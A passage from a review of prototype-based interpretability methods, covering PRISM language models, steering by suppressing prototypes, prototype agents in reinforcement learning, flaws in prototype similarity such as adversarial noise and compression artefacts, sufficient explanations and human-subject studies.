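Here K is the number of prototypes, n is the number of positions in a batch of training text, and aₜᵢ is the activation of prototype i at position t. Minimising R₁ pulls each prototype towards the hidden state of at least one position, while minimising R₂ pulls the hidden state of every position towards at least one prototype. The earlier image network by Li and colleagues had a very similar pair of terms.

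Ley and colleagues tested the effect on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using a model with 124 million parameters. The clustering terms raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest real position from 0.18 to 0.99, while the prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. In a story about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most without clustering favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With clustering, the one that contributed most favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter".

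PRISM has no projection step. Ley and colleagues argue that a position in the training text has only one observed next token, while its hidden state represents many possible ones. If a story continues "fixed with a little" with "glue", that passage would be a poor label for a hidden state that could equally lead to "love" or "patience". They instead treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster and show several nearby passages. The high similarities weaken the objection that an unprojected prototype is just a list of numbers. However, cosine similarity ignores vector length, and even when one passage is very close, the others shown may not be.

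The prototypes also have to be trained from the start. When Ley and colleagues added them to an already trained model, the average similarity to the closest position was at most 0.47.

### One prediction in a children's story

In one TinyStories example, Timmy learns that something broken "can be fixed with a little ___". PRISM gives high probabilities to "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience". Sixteen prototypes are active, and Ley and colleagues show four of them.

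| Prototype | What its training passages have in common | Tokens it supports |
|---|---|---|
| P605 | Set phrases | bit |
| P76 | Practical help | help, work, fix |
| P884 | Care, effort and creativity | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| P497 | Social support | help, love, patience |

"Help" gets most of its score from P76 and P497, and "bit" gets most of its score from P605. A reader can follow these links to passages from other stories. But the display combines the other twelve prototypes and the residual in one column, so it doesn't show how much of that column is unexplained.

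The larger models learn less tidy prototypes from web text. One is active after phrases like "cultivates in each student a sense of" and favours "purpose" and "belonging". Another completes place names. The passage shown for it mentions "The Riverwalk in San", but the prototype's top token is "Francisco" instead of "Antonio". The prototype evidently covers names that begin with "San", though a reader might wrongly infer from the passage that it is about Texas. In the earlier version, Ley and Adebayo found that over half of the prototypes dealt with word forms and grammar. These may be accurate explanations, but a reader can learn little from them about where a fact or an opinion came from.

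### The cost in accuracy

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. They compared the PRISM models with ordinary models that had the same backbone and training data, but only at 10 billion tokens. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, and the average score on seven multiple-choice tests.

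| Training text and model size | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Test average, ordinary | Test average, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20% | 44.88% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89% | 48.95% |
| Nemotron-CC, 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67% | 47.32% |

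PRISM's average test score is within 2.5 percentage points of the ordinary model's in every row, and slightly higher in one. Even a gap this small matters, because random guessing would average about 36% on these tests. In the last row, PRISM loses about a sixth of the ordinary model's improvement over guessing. PRISM's perplexity is also worse in all five comparisons.

The good result at 1.6 billion parameters doesn't show that the loss in performance disappears as models grow, because that model also used twice as many prototypes as the smaller ones, with 32 active at a time instead of 256, and the gap remained on the other dataset. The model trained on 50 billion tokens averaged 49.75%, about the same as the ordinary model reached with a fifth of the text. Training ran at 97.3% of the ordinary model's speed.

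### How much of a prediction do the prototypes explain?

In the TinyStories model, the prototypes supply 94% of the positive support for the correct next token. But the small residual they leave out matters a good deal to the final probabilities. When Ley and colleagues removed it, the loss rose by 0.64, which nearly doubles the perplexity, from about 3.5 to 6.6.

Removing the prototypes and keeping the residual raised the loss by 8.08, which confirms that most of the score passes through them. The loss rose by almost as much, 7.92, in the version without clustering, whose prototypes resembled no real text, so the increase doesn't show that the prototypes are meaningful.

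The size of the residual depends on how many prototypes may be active at once. The table also gives the rank of the correct token in the token lists of the active prototypes, weighted by their contributions. A low rank means the prototypes point specifically to that token.

| Active prototypes | Rise in loss without the residual | Rank of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.95 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 15.4 |
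| 32 | 0.36 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 0.20 | 43.1 |

A short list of prototypes is easier to read and more specific, but it leaves more to the residual. With 64 prototypes the residual matters little, but few people would read 64 explanations for one word. Ley and colleagues report these removal tests only for TinyStories. For the larger models, they report that the residual is small, but not how much it affects predictions.

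The prototypes are also only at the output, as the paper's limitations section acknowledges. In the Timmy example, they show that a prototype for care and kindness raised the score of "love", but not why the backbone activated that prototype. The largest PRISM model has 48 layers before the prototypes. On current evidence, the prototypes explain most of the last step in a small model and very little of the computation before it. Ley and colleagues propose adding prototypes inside the backbone, which might show how earlier prototypes activate later ones.

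### Tracing predictions to training text

Prototypes can also speed up training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction. A common estimate is the influence score

g_q · H⁻¹g_s,

where g_q and g_s are the directions in which the prediction q and the training example s would move the model's parameters, and H describes how the loss curves around its current position. For a whole language model, these quantities are enormous.

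PRISM calculates the score for the prototypes alone. A training position affects only its few active prototypes, so a short record of those prototypes, their activations and the next token replaces most of the calculation. The clustering terms also make distant groups of prototypes less likely to be active together, so a much simpler version of H is a reasonable approximation.

With these records stored in advance, PRISM ran a query 470 times faster than EK-FAC, an established method for whole models. The headline figure of about 500 comes from this result. Without the stored records, PRISM was only twice as fast. Ley and colleagues made the comparison on the 124-million-parameter story model, with five query passages.

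The fast version kept about 80% of the top-ranked training passages found by PRISM's own full calculation, and its rankings overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC. Ley and colleagues leave to future work the more important test of whether the prediction would change if someone removed those passages and retrained the model. The result could well differ from what the fast scores suggest, because retraining would also change the backbone, which the fast score treats as fixed.

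### Suppressing prototypes

Each prototype contributes separately to the token scores, so an operator can reduce its contribution while the model writes, without retraining. Ley and colleagues used this to suppress sexual content. A keyword filter picked out 86 of the 16,384 prototypes by the tokens they favour. At each step, the program subtracted five times those prototypes' contributions from the token scores. Subtracting each contribution once would have switched the prototypes off, so the larger subtraction also steers the model away from the tokens they favour.

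They generated 50,000 pairs of texts, with and without suppression, and had another language model rate the sexual content from 0 to 2. The average rating fell from 0.668 to 0.154 with suppression. Of the 555 texts rated 2 without suppression, 475 fell to 0 and none stayed at 2. But about 12% of the texts rated 0 without suppression got a higher rating with it, perhaps partly because the two versions diverge at random.

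The average rating for writing quality stayed at about 1 out of 2, but it measured fluency, not whether the text was on topic. With the prototypes suppressed, one continuation of a prompt about explicit images drifted into camera modes. The filter also caught prototypes that favour words such as "woman", "female" and "transgender", and one about sexual health. Suppressing these might make the model avoid legitimate medical or social topics, and the test would not detect it. Ley and colleagues acknowledge the false positives and suggest that people review the list. A comparison with a simple penalty on the same words would show how much the prototypes add.

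Small adjustments can also improve answers. Ley and colleagues kept the 1.6-billion-parameter model fixed and learned, for each of four multiple-choice tests, which active prototypes to boost or suppress. In one case, the model first answered that an incandescent bulb produces more "white light" than an LED. It changed its answer to "heat" after the adjustment suppressed a prototype for colours and boosted prototypes for electricity and heat.

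Accuracy rose by 2.72 points on average, compared with 0.32 for the same procedure with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that extracts features from a trained model. More than half of the average gain came from one test, ARC-Easy, which improved by 6.39 points. The average excludes tests with two options, on which neither method gave consistent gains.

### Agents that compare situations

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, for example when driving a simulated car. Like a classifier, it usually has a backbone that encodes the current situation and a last layer that turns the encoding into an action. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduces the prototype-wrapper network, or PW-Net, which keeps the trained backbone but replaces the last layer with a comparison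 to example situations that a person has chosen for each action, such as a typical left-hand bend.

PW-Net scores each action by how similar the current input is to that action's prototypes, using ProtoPNet's formula and weights set by hand. If the current view is much closer to the left-hand bend than to a right-hand one, and the weights are equal, the car turns left. The prototypes decide the action, but the wrapped agent is a new one that may act differently from the original, so the explanation applies only if people use the wrapped version.

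Choosing the examples by hand is slow, and for some tasks hardly possible. A simulated humanoid learning to stand up has 17 controls, and its situations are long lists of physical quantities that nobody can judge at a glance. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, find the prototypes automatically:

1. They run the trained agent and record its encodings and actions.
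2. They sort the encodings into classes by action. If several controls act at once, the strongest one determines the class.
3. They train a small network that places encodings of the same class close together and different classes far apart, while roughly preserving the local shape of the data. It also learns one central point for each class.
4. They take the recorded situation nearest to each central point as the prototype and use it in PW-Net.

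The table compares the average rewards. Higher is better, including for the negative scores in Acrobot.

| Task | Original agent | PW-Net with earlier prototypes | PW-Net with automatic prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing | 219.56 | 220.72 | 220.91 |
| Pong | 12.07 | 10.72 | 14.96 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.32 | 308.27 | 312.10 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 216.38 | 218.01 |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 |
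| Acrobot | −85.54 | −84.67 | −83.12 |

The automatic prototypes preserve the agents' performance on all six tasks. Most of the apparent gains are small, and the humanoid's difference of 182 points is well within the uncertainty of about 840. In the middle column, people chose the prototypes only for CarRacing and Pong, and Vamshi and Yang copied those two results from the original work. For the other four tasks, they chose the earlier prototypes by simple rules, such as averaging the situations for each action, and these did nearly as well as the new method.

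Poorly chosen prototypes can still ruin an agent. In CarRacing, the reward fell to −1.56 with cluster centres as prototypes, and to −10.23 when the prototypes were learned together with the task, as in ProtoPNet. But *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* reports that a different design that learns prototypes and shares them between actions earned the same reward as existing methods without human help.

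Explaining each action with a single example situation is brief but may hide important differences. For the walking and humanoid tasks, Vamshi and Yang sort actions by the strength of a control and ignore its direction, so one prototype can represent both bending and straightening a joint. In CarRacing, where left and right have separate classes, they also tested whether the prototypes helped people anticipate the car's failures.

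*This State Looks Like That* describes ProtoSAC, which trains an agent with prototypes from the start instead of having it imitate an earlier agent. Each prototype represents a cluster of situations and has its own range of likely actions. The agent mixes these ranges according to how similar the current situation is to each prototype. On continuous control tasks, it earned about as much reward as the standard version of the same learning algorithm. However, because the agent mixes the ranges, its action can fall between those of two prototypes and match neither, so a person would need to see the similarities as well as the examples.

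## Does what a network treats as similar look similar to a person?

The explanation "this looks like that" helps a viewer only if the network's measure of similarity agrees with the viewer's own. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, write that the explanation assumes ProtoPNet treats two patches as similar if and only if a person does. They argue that if the two measures disagree, a viewer would have to interpret the embeddings directly, and these come from a backbone that nobody can interpret.

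A network may give a high similarity score to patches that look different to a person, or a low score to patches that look alike. Even if its scores matched a person's judgments perfectly on a set of photographs, the network might be using the grass where the person uses the dog's ears. But people don't always agree with each other about similarity, so a few contrived exceptions would not make prototypes useless. It matters more how often exceptions occur and whether a viewer could notice them.

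### Noise and compression

Hoffmann and colleagues tested both directions with ProtoPNets trained on the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011. In the first test, they took a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then searched for pixel changes that would lower the prototype's score at the head and raise it at the stomach. They allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. In one published example, the prototype then scored higher at the stomach than it had at the head in the original photograph. The network still predicted the right species, so checking only the label would not have revealed the problem.

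To find out how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move the matches of the five highest-scoring prototypes in each, counting a success if at least one moved. They also tried adversarial training, which adds similar noise to the training pictures.

| Backbone | Success rate, ordinary training | Success rate, adversarial training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
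|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 34.0% | 75.8% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.0% | 27.0% | 79.6% | 58.8% |

Adversarial training prevents most of these failures but lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points, which few users would accept. The test shows that a similarity score can depend on details that no person can see. It is weak evidence about everyday use, though, since nobody adds such noise to ordinary photographs, and ordinary image classifiers are also vulnerable to it.

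The second test is more realistic. The JPEG format shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint marks called artefacts. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained new networks on the mixture. They then compared the prototypes' scores on test photographs of those 100 species with and without compression. In their examples, removing the artefacts sharply lowered the scores of the best-matching prototypes and changed the prototypes' ranking, although the two versions looked almost the same to a person.

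The networks had evidently learned to use the artefacts to tell which half of the species a bird belonged to. They correctly classified 80% to 82% of test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% of the originals. A viewer would have seen a beak matched with a beak and had no reason to suspect that compression mattered. The same could happen in medicine if most scans of one disease came from one machine.

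This fault is much easier to reduce. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training pictures, regardless of species, the scores became much steadier, though not completely. Accuracy on the original photographs was then 76% to 78%, at most about two points below that of networks trained only on clean pictures. Accuracy on the compressed test set fell by five to seven points, probably because the artefacts no longer indicated the species. The remedy works only for artefacts that somebody has anticipated.

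### Birds matched with cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether a bird classifier's prototypes need to show birds. They used ProtoViT, whose prototypes consist of up to four small image pieces. After training it on CUB-200-2011, they replaced each stored prototype with the closest match from a collection of car photographs and refitted the last layer. In its explanations, the model then matched a bird's eye to a headlight, for example, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. They repeated the procedure with photographs of 13 bird species not in the dataset.

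| Backbone | Prototypes from the training birds | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the best backbone, the car prototypes lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points and did as well as prototypes from other birds. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. The projection step in training is meant to tie each prototype to a real part, but it ties it to the closest patch in whatever collection the researcher supplies, so a prototype may be tied to a headlight.

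A likely reason for the high accuracy is that the last layer receives about 2,000 similarity scores. Similarities to enough varied points can describe a bird's embedding well enough to classify it, even if none of the points came from a bird, just as distances to enough landmarks fix a position on a map. This also fits the earlier result that a digit classifier with random prototypes reached comparable accuracy.

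ProtoViT's usual bird prototypes could still be meaningful despite this experiment. The model's backbone had learned from birds, and the experiment replaced the bird parts with the car patches that the backbone placed closest to them. Some of the matches make sense to a person, such as orange feathers with orange paint or a black wing with a black car door. With its ordinary prototypes, a network may still match heads with heads most of the time. Using cars removes the reassurance of seeing a bird beside a bird, which Baniecki and Biecek think leads viewers to confirm what they already expect.

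Baniecki and Biecek also showed that someone who controls training can tamper with a prototype network so that its explanations hide why its predictions changed.

### Where the match lies

A viewer can also be misled about which part of the picture the network used. ProtoPNet highlights a match by enlarging its grid of similarity scores, but a score can depend on pixels outside the highlighted patch. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this spatial misalignment and propose a benchmark to measure it and a way to compensate for it. Schlinge and colleagues use a version of the benchmark in which they add noise outside the highlighted box and record how far the box moves and how much the score changes, neither of which would happen if the box contained everything the match depended on.

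*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) compares enlargement with two methods that trace a score back to individual pixels. SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the results over several noisy copies of the picture. Prototype relevance propagation, or PRP, works backwards through the network and divides the score among the pixels layer by layer. To test each method, the researchers blacked out the pixels it ranked as most important, up to 2% of the picture, and measured how much of the score remained. A lower remaining score means the method located the match better. They also counted the highlighted patches that lay almost entirely on the background.

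| Method | Score remaining, ProtoPNet | Score remaining, ProtoTree | Patches on background, ProtoPNet | Patches on background, ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 71% | 95% | 8.8% | 51.9% |
| SmoothGrads | 66% | 82% | 6.1% | 14.5% |
| PRP | 61% | 65% | 8.0% | 0.5% |
| Random pixels | 93% | 98% | | |

These figures are for test photographs of birds, with ResNet-50 as the backbone. For ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, enlargement was hardly better than choosing pixels at random. More than half of the patches it highlighted seemed to show branches or sky, while PRP placed almost all of them on the bird. This misalignment could easily have led a viewer to reject the network for a bias it didn't have. The gap is smaller for ProtoPNet partly because Xu-Darme and colleagues cropped its photographs to the bird, which left less background to highlight by mistake.

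Even an accurate highlight may be too small. For ProtoTree's prototypes, the score fell below a fifth of its original value only when about 7% of the pixels were blacked out. One cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers about 2% of a picture, so a highlight of that size would leave out most of what the score depends on. Schlinge and colleagues also found that PRP's highlights were most reliable for PIP-Net, while ProtoPNet's matches depended on wider areas that PRP didn't fully capture.

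### Colour, shape or texture

A correctly placed highlight still doesn't show what the network responds to in that region. A patch with a pelican's head contains a white neck and a long orange beak, and the score could depend on the colour of either or the shape of the beak. To separate these possibilities, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, make five new versions of the picture, with changed hue, lower saturation, lower contrast, smoother texture or warped shapes. They measure how far the prototype's score falls at the same place in each version, and use the fall as the measure of that characteristic's importance for that picture.

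Suppose a prototype of a spaniel's ear scores 2.4 on a photograph, 2.3 after the hue is changed and 1.1 after the shapes are warped. The importance is the drop in score, 0.1 for hue and 1.3 for shape, so the match depends mainly on the shape of the ear.

Nauta and colleagues describe a prototype in general by averaging its importance scores over all the training pictures, giving more weight to pictures where the prototype scores highly. Without the weights, pictures that don't contain the part would lower the average. Suppose shape has an importance of 1.0 in a picture where the ear prototype scores 3, and 0.02 in a picture where it scores 0.1. The plain average is 0.51, but the weighted average is 0.97.

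The results showed that several prototypes were easy to misread. For a prototype showing red webbed feet, hue was the most important characteristic, and the closest matches from other species were red, although a person might expect it to match other birds with webbed feet. Hue mattered little for a prototype showing a red eye, which also matched dark-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye. A prototype from the spotted catbird, a green bird, matched a patch of a different colour because of texture, contrast and shape. Several prototypes of the white pelican looked alike to a person but depended on different characteristics.

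This evidence is useful because it tests causes directly, and the other matches of the red feet and the red eye support the interpretations. But smoothing the texture can also change shapes slightly, so the five characteristics aren't fully separate. The method also can't detect a cause that nobody has included, such as a compression artefact. Nauta and colleagues report that the importance scores don't differ significantly between training and test pictures, but their p-values are far below 0.05, which would normally indicate a difference. Either the test or its description seems to be wrong, so it's unclear whether the scores are stable.

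### How many similarities guarantee a prediction?

A viewer may understand every displayed match and still be unable to infer the prediction. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) define an abductive latent explanation as a set of prototype similarities that guarantees the prediction, so that any input with the same similarities must get the same label. They illustrate it with a small network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

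| Prototype | Similarity score in the photograph | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores add up to 47 for the emperor and 115 for the royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation that displays only the best match would show the royal's beak, which scored 8. But another photograph could have the same score for that beak and scores of 6 and 7 for the emperor's beak and neck patch. The emperor's total would be 137, and the network would predict an emperor penguin while the explanation still showed the royal's beak.

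Soria and colleagues find a sufficient set by adding prototypes from the highest score to the lowest until no other label is possible. In this example, the second prototype, the neck patch, completes the set even though it is evidence for the emperor penguin. It scores 3, so no remaining prototype can score more than 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor's beak and the black back score 3 and the crest scores 0. The totals are then 81 for the emperor and 95 for the royal, so the prediction can't change.

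Real networks need far longer lists of similarities. ProtoPNet's designers recommended displaying as many prototypes as each class has, usually ten, but in practice explanations often show only three or four. On the bird photographs, Soria and colleagues needed an average of 239 similarities to guarantee a prediction, with averages of 217 for right predictions and 352 for wrong ones. On photographs of cars, the averages were 12 for right predictions and 141 for wrong ones. They suggest that an unusually long list could warn of an error.

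The average exceeded ten on every dataset except handwritten digits, and Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading. Their conclusion is convincing for the birds, but an average alone doesn't prove it for the cars. If correct predictions needed 12 similarities on average, ten may have been enough for many of them.

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) later extended the method to other designs. The table gives the average number of similarities needed on the bird photographs when similarities are added in order of score.

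| Network | Accuracy | Similarities needed | Share of all prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 16% |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 | 4.7% |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 30.5% |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 2.9% |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 2.3% |

PIP-Net needs by far the shortest list. It has no negative weights and links each class to only a few prototypes, so another class has fewer ways to win. TesNet, which compares the directions of embeddings, is the most accurate of the five and also needs far fewer similarities than ProtoPNet. A network can therefore have a shorter sufficient explanation without losing accuracy. Soria and colleagues did not prune any of the networks, and they note that removing or merging prototypes would shorten the lists.

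The length of the list doesn't measure how many prototypes influence a typical prediction, because the guarantee covers every combination of scores the list allows, including many that no photograph could produce. The geometry of the embedding space can rule some of these out. If a region is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the region must be between 4 and 6 from the second. On CIFAR-10, where the network treats each small photograph as a single region, using this geometry reduced the average list from 41 similarities to about 9.

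For larger pictures, however, the geometric method has to consider each region separately. On the bird images, it needed an average of 671 pairs of a region and a prototype to explain a correct prediction. For wrong predictions, it needed all 98,000 pairs, so it did not explain them.

A sufficient list would make a prototype explanation complete, but it wouldn't make the similarities meaningful to a person. Soria and colleagues could calculate an equally valid guarantee for ProtoViT's car prototypes.

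### Automatic scores for three networks

Schlinge and colleagues combined 22 automatic measures, 13 of them new, in a software library called QuanProto and applied them to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. Some of the measures count prototypes and weights. Others test whether a network's main prototypes stay the same when the picture changes slightly, whether they differ from one another, and whether each one keeps to a particular part of the object. These tests cover the five highest-scoring prototypes in each picture.

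To measure stability, they slightly changed the brightness, contrast, colours and sharpness of each picture and added noise and light JPEG compression, all at once. PIP-Net's prototypes changed least in both score and location. This is unsurprising, because PIP-Net is trained to match altered versions of a patch with the same prototype.

PIP-Net's five main prototypes were nearly always in different places, while ProtoPNet's were often close together and had similar embeddings. Schlinge and colleagues infer that ProtoPNet's backbone mostly encodes general shapes and colours instead of separate parts.

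All three networks did poorly at keeping each prototype to one body part, although PIP-Net did slightly better. A prototype might seem to show a wing in one photograph but match several parts across the test set. The PIP-Net paper had reported better results, but it looked only at the ten training images closest to each prototype. Explanations also usually show the closest images, so they probably make prototypes look more consistent than they are.

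The size of this fault is uncertain because of how Schlinge and colleagues calculate consistency. They record how often a prototype covers each body part, then average these frequencies over the parts. If the average includes parts that the prototype never covers, a prototype that always covered only the beak would score just 1/15 on the bird photographs, which have 15 labelled parts. A prototype that always covered the whole bird would get a perfect score. The mismatches they found by looking at the pictures are better evidence for their conclusion than the score is.

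PIP-Net was the best of the three networks overall, but none of these measures shows that a person would see the same similarity as the network. For example, a prototype could be stable, distinct and always on the beak, yet respond to compression artefacts there. Only tests that change the suspected cause, or ask people for their own similarity ratings, can detect this kind of disagreement.

### How defenders reply

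Defenders can fairly answer that the faults come mainly from the backbone rather than from the use of prototypes. An ordinary classifier with the same backbone would also respond to invisible noise or compression, and it wouldn't show any matches for a viewer to question. Hoffmann and colleagues say they don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they present their results as a call for caution. They think a person can easily notice a bad match between birds, but they worry about medical images, where few people can judge whether two patches really look alike.

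This reply is right about the cause, but it weakens the claim that such networks are interpretable by design. A person can check how ProtoPNet adds up its similarity scores, but not how the backbone produced them. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that these networks are not yet inherently self-explaining, but consider them a step towards more interpretable models.

Another reply is that better design and training can reduce the faults. PIP-Net's results support this for stability and for the length of sufficient explanations, and PRP corrects many misplaced highlights. But the improvements so far address separate faults. PIP-Net's prototypes still match several body parts, and even an accurate highlight doesn't show whether colour or shape caused the match.

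A more modest defence treats prototypes as a way to find questions about a model, not as a complete explanation of it. Baniecki and Biecek accept this use. If a network matches a bird with a car, or red feet with red feathers, an analyst has something specific to test, for instance with the altered pictures of Nauta and colleagues. For high-stakes decisions, Baniecki and Biecek suggest considering concept bottleneck models instead, which first predict named concepts such as "red wing" and then use them to choose a class. Because the concepts are named, people don't have to guess what a prototype stands for, but the original version of these models needs training pictures labelled with every concept. A network could also learn to predict "red wing" from something other than the wing, so the names would need testing too.

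## Do prototypes and criticisms help people understand or judge a model?

Experiments on these explanations test at least three abilities in people: sorting new examples into the right classes, predicting a model's answer, and telling when that answer is wrong. The sorting task tests what people have learned about the data. Many studies also record which explanations people like, but someone can like an explanation without understanding the model any better.

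Success at one task is easy to mistake for success at another. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 dog photographs correctly, someone who knows the breeds could label all 100 correctly, predict 90 of the classifier's answers and spot all ten errors without seeing any explanation. Someone who knows nothing about dogs but trusts the classifier completely would judge 90 of its answers correctly and miss every error. Researchers therefore often use topics unfamiliar to participants, such as bird species, or hide the names of the classes. As with fidelity scores, they need to report results separately for the classifier's right and wrong answers.

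### The pilot study of criticisms

The main evidence that criticisms help people is a small pilot study in the 2016 paper on MMD-critic, which Jitkrittum reproduces. Four men each answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. Each question showed six related groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new photograph belonged to. Guessing would be correct about 17% of the time. Every participant worked under all four conditions in the table, which gives averages with standard deviations in brackets.

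| Pictures shown for each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20%) | 1.37 (0.80) |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41%) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Random examples | 55% (38%) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| All 100 images | 56% (33%) | 1.86 (0.67) |

The first three conditions used the same number of pictures, so the criticisms replaced some of the prototypes. People gave more correct answers with prototypes and criticisms than with prototypes alone, but took about a third longer.

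The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Four people each answered 18 scored questions, for a total of 72 answers, or about 18 per condition, so a difference of 12.5 percentage points is roughly two answers. A study would need around 150 independent answers per condition to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The gap between selected and random examples is more promising because it is wider, but it comes from the same four people.

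Even the number of participants is uncertain. The paper reports four participants, but a slide from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's talk gives n = 3. With only three, the order of the four conditions could not have been balanced as the paper describes.

The pilot also can't show that MMD-critic chooses good criticisms. One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that participants might have done as well with criticisms chosen at random. The same reviewer still wrote that the paper had "certainly shown" a benefit for people, which is far too strong for 18 answers per condition. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo called the study preliminary and planned a larger one, and their talk lists a comparison with outlier detection on human participants as future work.

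We found no later experiment that tests whether criticisms help people. Newer papers either cite the pilot or use computed scores. In *SAMOSA*, published nine years after the pilot, Kim, Khanna and Agiollo cite it as evidence for the value of criticisms. They suggest that atypical examples might also help people label data more accurately, but leave this for future work. Yampolsky and colleagues report that their criticisms for random forests are more diverse than their prototypes and lie farther from the training data. These results confirm that the selected records are unusual but don't show whether people learn anything from them.

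The pilot tested how well people sorted animals into groups, because the correct answer was the animal's actual group. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) instead describes it as a measure of how well people predict a model, with a nearest-neighbour classifier linking the examples to a prediction. The animal's group and the model's prediction match only when that classifier is right. A direct test would score people against the model's own labels, including its mistakes. The same paper describes such a test for Bayesian Teaching, a method that selects training examples to convey what a model has learned about each class. In that test, people choose which of two labels the model will give.

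In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) also tested what people learn about classes. They showed 15 people the prototypes for a class and asked them to pick that class from ten everyday ones, such as snowmobiles. People were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% with those of ProtoTree, whose early branches use prototypes that belong to no particular class. We learn little about the network from the 98%, since some of ProtoPNet's snowmobile prototypes show an entire snowmobile.

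### Can people tell when a model is wrong?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), short for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations, compares ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with GradCAM and BagNet, which colour the regions of a picture that count most towards a class. It reports 19 studies with 950 participants, 50 in each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

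In one of the tasks, participants saw a photograph of a bird and the explanation for a single prediction, and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. They were not told the predicted species or the true one. Borycki and colleagues later gave a similar task to 60 people per dataset to test EPIC, their method of rewriting a trained network's features as prototypes. The table combines the two sets of results for birds.

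| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent | 80.7% | 57.3% | 23.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| EPIC | 61.1% | 70.6% | −9.5 |

The last column matters most, because a person who accepted every prediction would score 100% in both of the others. ProtoPNet's explanations helped people somewhat to tell right predictions from wrong ones, about as much as BagNet's heatmaps did, while ProtoTree's hardly helped. With EPIC's explanations for the bird images, people accepted a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the right ones. Borycki and colleagues describe this as a difficulty in identifying wrong predictions, which understates the problem. EPIC did better on ImageNet, where people accepted 63.7% of right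 predictions and 55.3% of wrong ones.

Even ProtoPNet's difference may be too small to be useful. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 birds, and people accept its predictions at the rates in the table. With ProtoPNet's explanations, they would accept about 59 right predictions and 11 wrong ones. The accepted predictions would be 85% right instead of 80%, but people would have rejected 21 right ones. They would make the right decision about 68 birds, compared with 80 if they accepted every prediction. With EPIC's explanations, only 78% of the accepted predictions would be right, which is less than the 80% without any checking.

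Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Baniecki and Biecek had the same worry about showing a picture of one bird beside another. Confirmation bias could lead people to over-rely on a model, acting on its answers even when they are wrong.

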